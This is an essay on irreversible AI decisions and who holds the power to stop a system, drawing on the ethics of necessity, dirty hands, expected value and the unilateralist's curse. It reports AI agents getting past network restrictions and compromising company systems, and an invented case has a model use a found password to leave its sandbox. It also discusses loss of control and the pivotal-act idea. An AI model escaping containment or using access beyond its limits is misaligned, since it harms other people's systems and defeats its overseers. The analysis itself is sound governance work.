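# Irreversible decisions in AI development: whether the stakes can force one person's hand, and who should hold the power to stop a system

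## Which decisions about AI cannot be undone, and what "forced" can mean

An irreversible decision in AI development is a choice about an AI system whose main effect nobody can later reverse. Examples include publishing a model for anyone to download and destroying every copy of a model. A small number of people in companies and governments make these choices, often with little time and poor evidence. People disagree about whether the stakes can grow so high that a responsible person has no choice but to act. They also disagree about who should hold the power to stop a system, and who should check that person. Both disputes depend on how developers build and run AI, and on what "forced" means, since people use the word in at least five ways.

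Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it an immense number of examples. Each time the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. After training, the weights form a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

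Deployment means putting a system to use, either within the company or with outside customers. An autonomous agent is a model with extra software that lets it plan, pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world, for instance by running programs or using the web. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. A frontier system is one of the most capable models of its time, together with the software and computers that run it.

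### What can be taken back

Most of the sorting comes down to two facts about the weights: whether the developer still has a copy, and whether anybody else does.

| Decision | What happens | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training, testing or use stops for a time; the weights stay | Yes, though the lost time is gone |
| Withdrawal from users | Customers lose access; the company keeps the model | Yes |
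| Termination, weights kept | Operation ends, with no plan to resume | Yes, until somebody deletes the weights |
| Deletion | The developer destroys every copy of the weights | No |
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | No, once others have copied them |
| Starting a risky run | A model trains or acts under conditions that may be unsafe | The run, yes; its effects outside the company, often not |
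| Doing nothing | Whatever is under way goes on | Yes at first, then no |

Open release is the best documented of the irreversible decisions. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can still find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model can also roll out a fix to every user at once, whereas the publisher of open weights cannot make anyone install one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about recalling released models. It adds that users can remove the built-in safeguards by further training or get around them with cleverly worded requests, and it proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of risk.

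Open release is not necessarily wrong. Open weights let researchers study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and the benefits may well outweigh the risk if a model is too weak to be dangerous. A developer can also give access to progressively larger groups before publishing the weights, which cannot be undone.

Deleting a dangerous model may sometimes be the safest choice, but it also destroys the best evidence about what went wrong. Training a replacement would take the same money and months again, with no guarantee of getting the same model back. Deletion also removes the model only if the developer holds every copy. If a thief had already taken one, the thief would then be the only one who had it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft, but they thought the industry's security might not hold against sophisticated attackers.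 Terminating a model but keeping its weights, as at least one company has promised to do with its retired models, preserves the evidence, though the developer must then keep the weights secure.

A risky run is hard to place in the table because only part of it can be undone. An engineer can stop the computation and go back to an earlier saved copy of the weights, but that doesn't reverse what the system has already done to other people's computers. The most extreme case is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

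Doing nothing belongs on the list for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies face a smaller version of it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which agents in training and in security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. Nobody in that account decided to let this happen, and it is easy to read too much into the May signals with hindsight. Still, about two months passed without a decision, and some of the results could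 not be undone afterwards.

A decision about stopping a system can go wrong through a false stop, which halts a safe system, or a missed stop, which fails to halt a dangerous one. If the stop is a pause, a false stop mostly loses time, while a missed stop can cause a loss nobody can reverse. This favors pausing over the other options, and part of its appeal is what economists call option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. But this advantage is not decisive. A false stop by deletion is permanent, and a long pause may let a less careful competitor take the lead permanently.

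### An invented case

The company and people in this case are invented. The company is six weeks into training a frontier system. In part of the training, the model works as an agent, writing and running code inside a sandbox. On a Friday night, the monitoring software flags that the model has used a password from a stray log file to reach a server outside the sandbox and has written files there. This was plainly outside its permitted limits. Nobody yet knows what the files contain or whether anything has left the company's network. The cause may be little more than a careless permission setting. The nearest competitor is a few months behind.

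The head of safety can let the run continue and watch it closely, pause it, or delete the weights. She can also warn people outside the company, with or without taking one of those steps. Only the pause is easy to reverse. A warning doesn't change the system, but nobody can make the people who heard it forget it. Her job description makes her responsible for safety but leaves open whether she may halt a training run against the chief executive's wishes.

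Four other people matter:

- The engineer on duty sits at the console and could stop the run within a minute. His instructions are to do so only on an order. If he thinks the run should stop and no order comes, he is a candidate for moral distress, the strain of judging an act right and having no way to do it.
- The chief executive can order a stop, and can overrule one. He also answers to investors for the schedule.
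- A director sits on the board committee that oversees safety. She can question the chief executive and, with enough votes, replace him, but she knows only what managers choose to report.
- An official at a government agency has never heard of the run. Whether she could order a halt if she had depends on the law where the company operates.

### Ability and authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is about whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control is about whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should use that ability. An engineer might be able to stop a run but lack permission, while the chief executive has permission but probably doesn't know how. Institutional control requires technical control but does not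 follow from it, since a working off switch protects nobody if no one is allowed to press it. Anthropic's published rules and a draft code from Microsoft both require that a model never resist shutdown, which helps whoever presses the switch but doesn't settle who that should be.

On this account, an outside evaluator who can inspect a system and publish objections to it still has no control over it, because the evaluator cannot stop it. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a system, as distinct from the right to advise. For decisions that nobody can reverse, Rosenbacke and colleagues add that control exists only if someone can block the decision before its effects become permanent. For example, a board that cannot meet until Monday has no control over a permanent deletion on the Friday before.

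*Who Can Say No?* argues for a set of reforms. A reader may doubt the reforms but still accept the distinction, which the invented case supports. The head of safety has the information, the chief executive has the authority, and the director has some independence, but all three are short of time. The company as a whole has nearly everything it needs to stop the run, yet it could easily fail to do so.

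If a company does stop, it halts one system while the rest of the field continues. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own pace but not the others', so a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Stopping everyone is a different kind of act, and the decision belongs to different people. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course, favour an eventual worldwide "Halt" on frontier AI. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argues that a Halt would have to cover both dangerous training and deployment, reach every country and last for years, perhaps decades.

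Such a halt would require preparation, so Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional machinery that a legitimate authority would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They don't specify the authority, which might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. A pause by the United States alone could gain some time if its lead were large enough; otherwise, China would have to pause as well. They also don't say how many false alarms would be tolerable, but they warn that using the switch too late would be fatal.

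Many people reject their forecast, but the distinction does not depend on it, and it matters for any argument that appeals to the fate of the world. By pausing, the head of safety can prevent the harm that this run would have done. If she is worried about the harm that a competitor's run might do next spring, her pause can at most help prevent it.

### Five senses of "forced"

Whatever the head of safety does on Friday night, she may later tell the board that she was forced to do it. She could mean any of five things, only one of which would free her of all blame.

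That one is physical compulsion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Thomas Aquinas recognised two forms of it: others drag a man along by force, or violence stops his limbs from doing what he wills. In either case he does not act voluntarily and bears no blame. In an AI company, the likely version is that someone has revoked the head of safety's access, and the run continues whatever she decides. The excuse fits an old principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* sets out, that a person is morally responsible for an act only if she could have done otherwise. Philosophers mostly took the principle for granted until Harry Frankfurt challenged it in 1969. He described people who choose for themselves to do what someone else would have made them do anyway, and who still seem responsible.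 Similarly, if the head of safety doesn't know her access is gone and never tries to pause the run, it would be strange to excuse her for not trying, even though she could not have stopped it.

A threat is different, because the person under threat still chooses. Robert Nozick's analysis, also from 1969, is the usual starting point, and the invented case can illustrate it. The chief executive wants to keep the head of safety from pausing the run. He tells her that he will dismiss her if she pauses it, which makes pausing worse for her than not pausing. She believes him and does not pause, partly to avoid dismissal. If all of this holds, he has coerced her. Aquinas and Thomas Hobbes both thought that acting from fear did not make an act involuntary, and Hobbes even held that promises extorted by fear are valid. The modern view assigns less blame. Kiener writes in *Coercion* that a person coerced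 into damaging someone's property is normally not blameworthy, "or at least less so". How much less presumably depends on what the person stood to lose and what they let happen, so the threat of dismissal would not excuse the head of safety much if the run were really dangerous.

Under Nozick's conditions, coercion requires someone who makes a demand and attaches a penalty to it, so high stakes alone don't coerce anyone. The danger of a model is not a demand on the head of safety, and competitors don't usually make such demands either. When executives say that the race forces them to go faster, nobody has threatened to penalize them if they don't. They are using "forces" in the loose sense in which people also call fashion or the economy coercive, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside.

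The executives may mean that no alternative is acceptable. A person can be forced in this sense without anyone threatening her. A captain who throws his cargo into the sea to save the ship in a storm acts under this kind of pressure, and the head of safety might too if all her options looked terrible. She would still be making a choice and would still have to answer for it, although sensible people would blame her less, or not at all, if she took the least bad option. Her own feelings can't decide what counts as acceptable, because then anyone upset enough about missing a deadline could claim that the deadline forced him. Other people must be able to apply the standard to her situation, which means looking at the options she rejected. If she could have chosen a pause, she would have to explain why it was unacceptable before claiming that she had to delete the system.

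A fourth sense is moral requirement, where "I had to" means that every other course would have been wrong. A duty applies only to someone who is able to neglect it, and she is to blame if she does. So a person who says that morality forced her hand is claiming to be right, which others can dispute, and is not disclaiming responsibility. This sense matters here because most arguments from extreme stakes aim to show that one option has become obligatory. Showing that does not establish that the person had no control over what she did.

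The last sense, and the hardest to pin down, is what the British philosopher Bernard Williams called practical necessity. The stock example is Martin Luther's "Here I stand, I can do no other", said when nobody was physically holding him there. Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), explains how Williams separated this from ordinary inability. If I cannot lift a weight, or cannot bring myself to touch a spider, I take that into account when I start deliberating, and I would fail if I tried. Practical necessity is a conclusion a person reaches by deliberating. She thinks through her situation, decides "I must" or "I cannot", and does not try the alternative. The conclusion is also a discovery, since she may not have known until then that she would refuse the alternative.

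Williams insisted that this sort of necessity is no excuse. He thought the act expresses the agent's character, and that few acts could be more her own. If the head of safety says she could not let that run go on, she has taken responsibility for stopping it.

Critics have questioned the word "necessity". Ton van den Beld pointed out that Luther is supposed to have added "God help me". People who need help to keep to a course are not literally unable to leave it, so van den Beld thought these supposed necessities were principles that the agent actively endorses. Taylor (1995), in *Moral Incapacity*, described a revolutionary who deliberates, decides to shoot a traitor and then finds that he cannot pull the trigger. All his reasoning had favoured shooting, so the incapacity can hardly have been its conclusion. Williams had an answer of sorts, which was that the incapacity need only be a conclusion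 the man could have reached by deliberating from dispositions he already had.

Altshuler's own objection bears more directly on people who run AI projects. He imagines a man who finds that he cannot refuse his beloved anything, even when she wants him to embezzle from the orphanage in his care. A year later he has changed, and the old "I cannot" looks to him like a weakness he is struggling to overcome. His sense of necessity was real both times but favored opposite actions, so it cannot by itself have had the authority to override his duty to the children. The same goes for a head of safety who finds that she cannot let a model exist. Her colleagues learn something about her, perhaps something admirable. But if she was right to delete the weights, it was because of what the model was likely to do, and they can examine that without considering her character.

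## The case that extreme stakes can compel one person to act

Most people think that some acts are wrong even when they would do some good. Many also think that if enough lives depended on it, somebody would have to do one of those acts anyway. Philosophers have defended the second view in several ways, and the criminal law has its own version. In all of these accounts, "forced" means morally required, or at least permitted. They differ on whether the person who acts has still done something wrong, and on who may call her to account.

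### Dirty hands

Machiavelli advised rulers to learn how not to be good. The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, asked what happens to the conscience of a ruler who takes the advice. In his main example, a politician wins office on a promise to end a colonial war. He has often said in public that torture is always wrong. When he arrives in the colonial capital, he learns that rebel bombs hidden in apartment buildings will go off within twenty-four hours, and that a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. He orders his officers to torture the man.

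Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give this order and is still guilty of a moral crime for giving it. A soldier who kills in a just war may be sad about it without having done wrong, but in Walzer's view the politician has broken a rule that he still believes in and that still applies to him. Refusing would have kept his hands clean, but he might then have failed in an office he had sought, which made him responsible for other people's lives.

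Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, find this confused. In their view, if torture was the best option, the politician did the right thing. The philosopher Kai Nielsen was not a utilitarian but held a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. He thought that people should always choose the lesser evil, and that those who do may feel guilty without being guilty. Walzer replies that people who break a moral rule for a good reason usually offer an excuse as well as a justification, which would be odd if the rule were only a summary of what tends to work. He adds that anyone who comes to see guilt as merely useful will stop feeling it. This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't show that the guilt is deserved. A utilitarian can say that people feel guilty only because they are slow to abandon the rules they were raised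 with.

Walzer would like the community to honour the politician for the good he did and punish him for the wrong. He compares this to civil disobedience, in which people break a law on principle and accept the penalty. But he admits that, apart from priests, nobody has the job of punishing politicians for justified wrongs. He also doesn't want to leave judgment to the politician's own conscience, since a leader who tells everyone how much he suffers is choosing his own punishment. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels have both criticised the idea of punishment, and one objection is that a person who did what he had to do does not deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the citizens share responsibility, it would be hypocritical to shame only the man who acted for them.

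The head of safety in the invented case resembles Walzer's politician in that she took the job. The engineer at the console has a better claim to be excused, since Walzer thinks most people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. A pause would cost money and anger the chief executive, but neither makes it immoral. The head of safety therefore needs Walzer's argument only for harsher acts, such as destroying the weights without permission or breaking into someone else's computers.

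### Supreme emergency

In 1973 Walzer argued that politicians often have to dirty their hands. One of his examples was a candidate who makes a corrupt deal with a local party boss to win an election. Four years later, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, he discussed a much rarer situation, which he called supreme emergency. His example was Britain's bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians. He argued, with some hesitation, that the bombing was justified in the first years of the war, while a Nazi victory was a real prospect, and that the later bombing was simply immoral.

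*Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) sets out two conditions for a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Both are required, so a terrible danger decades away does not qualify, and neither does an ordinary defeat that will happen tomorrow. In a later essay, Walzer described the second condition as a threat to a community's deepest values and its survival.

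When both conditions hold, the leader must do whatever is necessary to prevent the disaster, unless that would bring on a worse one. Walzer bases this duty on the leader's office. He thinks no government may leave the whole community at risk while it has some way to reduce the danger, even an immoral one. The rule against killing innocent people still applies when the leader overrides it, so he is guilty afterwards and others may criticise him for doing what he had to do.

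Brian Orend, another philosopher of war, thinks that the leader faces a true moral dilemma, in which he is morally required to do each of two things and cannot do both. He would do wrong by killing the enemy's civilians and wrong by failing to protect his own. Since people in that position will fight to survive whatever philosophers tell them, Orend offers them practical rules. They should:

- use extreme measures only as a last resort;
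- announce publicly what they intend to do;
- appeal for international help;
- act only for the sake of survival;
- have a reasonable chance of success.

Orend presents these as rules of prudence, but Sandin argues convincingly that most of them are really moral rules. If survival were all that mattered, secrecy might work better than an announcement, and a measure with a tiny chance of success would still be better than certain death.

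Walzer was writing about enemies, and an AI disaster might not involve any. Sandin tests the doctrine on a flu virus. In his example, a lethal strain is emerging among poor farming families who know nothing about it, and the only way to prevent a pandemic is to isolate them by force or make them take drugs that sometimes kill. He thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine can cover this, because a disease can destroy a community as completely as an army can, but he doubts the doctrine is right in either case. It seems to let leaders save their own small community by causing far more deaths elsewhere, as long as the deaths are spread thinly enough that no other community dies out.

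Sandin also points out that people in an emergency are in a poor position to know whether their remedy will cause something worse. The scientists who built the atomic bomb seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction throughout the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it could not, but everyone else's survival depended on their getting the calculation right.

Extending the doctrine to an AI company raises two further problems. First, the duty to save the community belongs to the people whom the community has put in charge of its survival, and executives are not among them. Walzer was much more sceptical of groups outside government that claimed to have no alternative, although he later allowed that they might have a case if they faced genocide. Second, the exception may be neutral, meaning that enemies can use it too, a problem that *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*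 raises about war. If one laboratory may break the rules because it thinks its competitor is about to cause a catastrophe, the competitor may do the same. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's exemption as narrow and consistent with the rest of his philosophy. That may well be true for states fighting a just war, but the exemption would be hard to keep narrow in an industry where many people already think the fate of the world is at stake.

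On the Friday night, the head of safety can't be confident that either condition holds, because she doesn't know how much harm the model could do. Even if she learned that the danger was immediate and terrible, deletion would not be a last resort while she could still pause the run.

### Thresholds

Supreme emergency is a special case of a more general view, threshold deontology. Deontologists believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Threshold deontologists think a moral rule binds only until the harm of keeping it passes some level, after which a person may, or perhaps must, break it. On some versions the rule then lapses and the person who breaks it has done nothing wrong, but on Walzer's version the rule stays in force and she has still done wrong. Other people can judge her by asking whether the harm had passed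 the threshold, provided they know where the threshold is.

The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), argued that any threshold for overriding a moral prohibition would be arbitrary. Suppose it becomes permissible to torture an innocent person to save 1,000 lives. Torture would then be wrong with 999 people in danger, but permissible once one more person walked into the building. The 1,000th life is worth no more than the others, so it is hard to see why adding it should make torture permissible. Someone who wanted to save the 999 could even make the torture permissible by pushing another person into danger with them. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) sums up Alexander's worry as the suspicion that thresholds are ad hoc, and that deontologists add them to escape embarrassing counterexamples when nothing else in their theory supports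 them.

Defenders can answer that the threshold is vague but real, just as there are heaps of sand even though no single grain turns a few grains into a heap. They can also compare the rule to a dam. Each life at risk raises the water a little, and the 1,000th is special only because it happens to bring the water to the top. Rejecting any threshold also has a drawback. Cook notes in a thesis defending moderate deontology (another name for the view) that an absolutist must let a catastrophe happen whenever breaking a rule is the only way to prevent it.

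These replies probably show that there can be a threshold, but they don't help much with finding it, and a person who has to act tonight needs to know roughly where it is. Legislators deal with a similar problem by choosing a line in advance, as they do with speed limits. A company could do the same for its training runs, so that the head of safety would not have to invent a threshold on the spot.

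Thresholds are harder to apply under uncertainty. A threshold of 1,000 lives doesn't settle what to do about a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths. People may also be unsure whether an act would break a moral rule, and some philosophers propose that the act is permissible if the probability that it would is low enough. Tarsney objects in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that this second threshold looks as arbitrary as the first. Arguments about AI are usually about probability. Hardly anyone who accepts thresholds would deny that the death of 8 billion people is past them, but people disagree enormously about how likely it is.

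### Expected value and tiny probabilities

Expected-value reasoning does not need a threshold. For each option, the person multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. She must then choose the option with the highest total. If she has done this properly, she has done nothing wrong, however horrible the act was. Anyone with the same evidence can judge her by checking her estimates.

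Many people already reason this way about insurance and road safety, where it works well, but it gives strange results when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people counts as 8 expected lives, so it outranks saving 5 people for certain. Anyone who acted on this would let 5 people die and almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call it fanaticism to be willing to make such trades however small the probability, as long as the prize is big enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can offset your doubt by promising a larger reward.

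Some philosophers accept these conclusions. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) gives several arguments for doing so. One of them, with invented numbers, starts by comparing saving 5 people for certain with a 99% chance of saving 5,000. The second option seems better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving 5 million seems better still. Each step multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of people by 1,000, and refusing any of these trades would seem unreasonable. After about 2,060 trades, the probability of saving anyone is below one in a billion, but if each option is better than the one before, this last option is still better than saving 5 people for certain.

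To avoid this conclusion, one must either refuse one of the trades or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that both options are hard to accept. Anyone who refuses a trade will sometimes pass up an immensely larger benefit to avoid a minute increase in risk. Many people will still prefer this to fanaticism, but their view has a problem too.

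Another response is to treat any probability below some level, perhaps one in a million, as zero. Alexander's question about why the line is there applies to this rule too. The rule also ignores large risks that are made up of many small ones. If a company made 10,000 separate decisions, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, it would ignore the risk every time and run a total risk of about 1 in 200.

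A more practical objection is that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to use them. Sandin and Wester (2009), in *The moral black hole*, examine the argument that emergencies justify extraordinary measures because an emergency could destroy morality itself. They point out that people in disasters rarely panic or loot. If the argument relies only on the possibility of moral collapse, they think it has problems similar to those of Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. A familiar reply to Pascal is that there might equally be a god who punishes believers. More generally, if bare possibilities count in favor of a conclusion, there are usually others that count against it.

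Suppose the head of safety in the invented case puts the chance that this run kills all 8 billion people at one in a million. That is 8,000 expected deaths, and she should clearly do something. She estimates that a pause would reduce the chance to one in 100 million but not to zero, because somebody might later resume the run carelessly. This leaves 80 expected deaths, which deletion would prevent. If the model would cost $400 million to replace, deletion would save lives at $5 million each, which many safety regulators would call a fair price. But she made up the figure of one in 100 million. If the true figure were one in 10 billion, each life would cost $500 million. She has no way to tell which figure is right, and there is a small chance that deletion would destroy evidence needed to prevent a later disaster. So the calculation supports a pause fairly well but is nearly useless for deciding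 whether to delete.

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe, including Barnett and Scher, think its probability is substantial, so it would be unfair to dismiss all such worries as fanaticism. Tiny probabilities arise mainly when someone asks how much difference one person can make with a single act.

### The legal defence of necessity

Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, allows a defence of necessity called "choice of evils". A person who breaks the law is justified if she believes she must do so to avoid harm to herself or someone else, and if that harm is greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. For example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin. The defence is unavailable if the law already provides for the situation, or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude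 the defence.

The hiker decides for herself whether the break-in is necessary, but the court decides afterwards which harm was greater. If it agrees with her, she has committed no crime. The law has no category for someone like Walzer's politician, who remains guilty even when everyone agrees that he chose correctly. Courts have also rejected the necessity defence. In 1884, English judges refused it to two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy.

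The Code limits the defence for someone who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the emergency or in judging that her act was necessary. If she was reckless, meaning that she consciously disregarded a serious risk, she cannot use the defence against any charge for which recklessness is enough to convict. If she was merely negligent, meaning that she should have noticed the risk, she loses it only for charges where negligence is enough. In either case, she keeps the defence for crimes that require purpose or knowledge.

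Suppose that an AI developer negligently lets an agent out of its sandbox and then breaks into a hospital's server to erase a copy of it. The server fails and a patient dies. Under the Code, the developer could not plead necessity to negligent homicide, but could still plead it to knowingly breaking into the server. Some states are stricter. New York requires that the emergency arise through no fault of the person who acts, which might deny the developer the defence completely. Federal law covers much computer crime, and in 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides.

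Fault also differs from person to person. A head of safety who had complained about stray passwords in March would be much less at fault than a chief executive who had ignored her.

The moral arguments probably need a similar limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses leaders who must go on doing wrong for a while to get out of a bad situation, such as an unjust war they inherited or started. It argues that they must also try to change the circumstances that led to the situation, or their appeal to necessity "should ring hollow". A company that claims an emergency left it no choice should therefore expect people to ask how the emergency came about and what it has done to prevent another.

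### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known argument of this kind about AI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that one careful group building a powerful AI safely would not be enough, because a less careful group would soon build a dangerous one. He concluded that while only one or a few groups have the technology, one of them must use it to carry out a "pivotal act", which prevents anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train models. He said that he wouldn't recommend this, and that he meant it to show roughly how powerful the act would need to be.

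If Yudkowsky is right that extinction is very likely without a pivotal act, the expected-value case for one is strong and doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. On that reasoning, the act would leave no remaining wrong, though the owners of the chips could judge it only afterward. But the case also requires that no government or agreement can stop the other groups in time, and that the group carrying out the act can control its own AI well enough to trust it with an enormous task. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to control an AI that well.

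Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, an essay published two months earlier. He thought merely intending a pivotal act was harmful. If outsiders learn that a company plans to shut down its competitors by force, they have good reason to fear it and race against it. The company's staff may also trust each other less. Critch thought people moved too quickly from the claim that somebody must stop dangerous AI to the claim that one company must do it alone. A company with a safe and very capable system could instead help the rest of the world see the danger and regulate it. Yudkowsky's side can reply that governments would be too slow, and much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true. Another problem is the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several groups can act alone, so the group that most overrates the act decides for everybody.

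A pivotal act is a kind of first strike, so Walzer's account of when states may strike first is a useful comparison. He rejects preventive wars against distant dangers. A state may attack first only when it faces a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an evident intent to injure it, active preparations that make this intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thinks that Israel met this test in June 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had announced that if war came, his goal would be to destroy Israel. In such circumstances, Walzer says, a state has been "forced to fight". Fear alone does not justify a first strike, and neither does an ordinary arms race, unless one side breaks an agreed limit.

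A competitor training a large model might meet the third part of this test, but it has no intent to injure anyone. Intent may be a poor guide to the danger, since an AI catastrophe could happen without ill will, and waiting for signs of ill will could mean waiting too long. But a group that burned other people's chips would still be attacking people who had not threatened it and who might have broken no law.

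Yudkowsky has since placed more emphasis on governments. In a March 2023 *Time* article, he called for states to agree to shut down large training runs and to enforce that agreement by military means if necessary. This answers part of Critch's objection, because a single company would no longer make the decision.

The argument for a pivotal act could easily give the head of safety a reason not to stop the run. If she believed that only her company's finished model could prevent its nearest competitor from causing a catastrophe, she would have to let the run continue despite what it did on Friday, and the chief executive would probably be glad to agree. If she thought her company's model was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, the same concern for humanity would lead her to pause the run, or even delete the weights. The right choice depends on a forecast about the next several months,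 which she cannot check before Monday.

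## The case that the stakes give one person no such licence

Someone can agree that preventing a catastrophe would justify almost anything and still deny that one person may act alone because she believes a catastrophe is coming. Her belief may be wrong, and the more people are able to act, the greater the risk that one of them acts on a mistaken belief. Even if she is right, she may lack the authority to decide for everyone else. She is also responsible for her own acts in a way that she is not responsible for what others might do if she held back. These arguments from error, legitimacy and integrity are independent, since a person who never made mistakes might still lack authority, and a person with full authority would still be responsible for her own acts. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, have a reply to each argument.

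### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises whenever each of several people can act without the others' consent. In its example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help other people prepare defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows. The paper assumes that everyone involved wants only the common good, so the problem comes entirely from honest mistakes.

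Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking the opposite. Each person then holds back with probability 1 − p. If their mistakes are independent, all n of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that somebody acts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 10% chance of acting by mistake, the probability that at least one of them does so is 41% with five people, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. The risk rises with the number of people even though no individual is more reckless.

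Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a model in which each person's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, but they don't cancel out, because a person who overestimates the value badly enough will act even if everyone else holds back. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of acting wrongly. With four such people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

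Economists know a similar problem from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. That bidder at least bears the loss himself. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, most of it owned by other people.

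Bostrom and colleagues argue that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. The obvious way is to talk to the others first. Sharing evidence may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and in cases like the virus the information is itself the danger. People may also still disagree after they have heard all the evidence.

A person who can't consult anyone can still correct her own estimate. She should ask what the act is probably worth if she is the most enthusiastic of the people who could do it, since that is when her decision makes the difference. In one version of the model, a person who alone can act should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1, which is about the size of a typical error.

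She can also keep her opinion but leave the decision to a group or a rule, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". She might follow the law, call for a majority vote or, if no vote is possible, act only if she expects she would win one. When five people each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would help, because only one person could then act. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 led to guidelines.

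Voting works much less well when people's mistakes are not independent. Five people who rely on the same faulty monitoring software will tend to be wrong together. The chance that at least one of them acts wrongly is then closer to 10% than to 41%, but a vote won't prevent the mistake.

A consequentialist can accept all of this as advice about estimating, and still argue that a person who has corrected for the curse should do whatever has the highest expected value, which may still be the drastic act if the stakes are large enough. This is a fair reply, and Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that acting alone is always wrong. But raising the stakes doesn't remove the curse, because people are also estimating how large the stakes are. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that rare disasters leave little data. Estimates of them depend heavily on each person's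 model and so differ widely, and the wider the spread, the further the most alarmed person is likely to be from the truth.

Armstrong also thinks society already controls the curse in most areas. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later tests are designed to catch the problem. He worries more about areas without such checks. In 2016 he named future AI, though not the AI of the time, as a new and under-regulated technology with a small chance of disaster.

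### Warnings and rescues

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and obeyed the result, he would have kept quiet.

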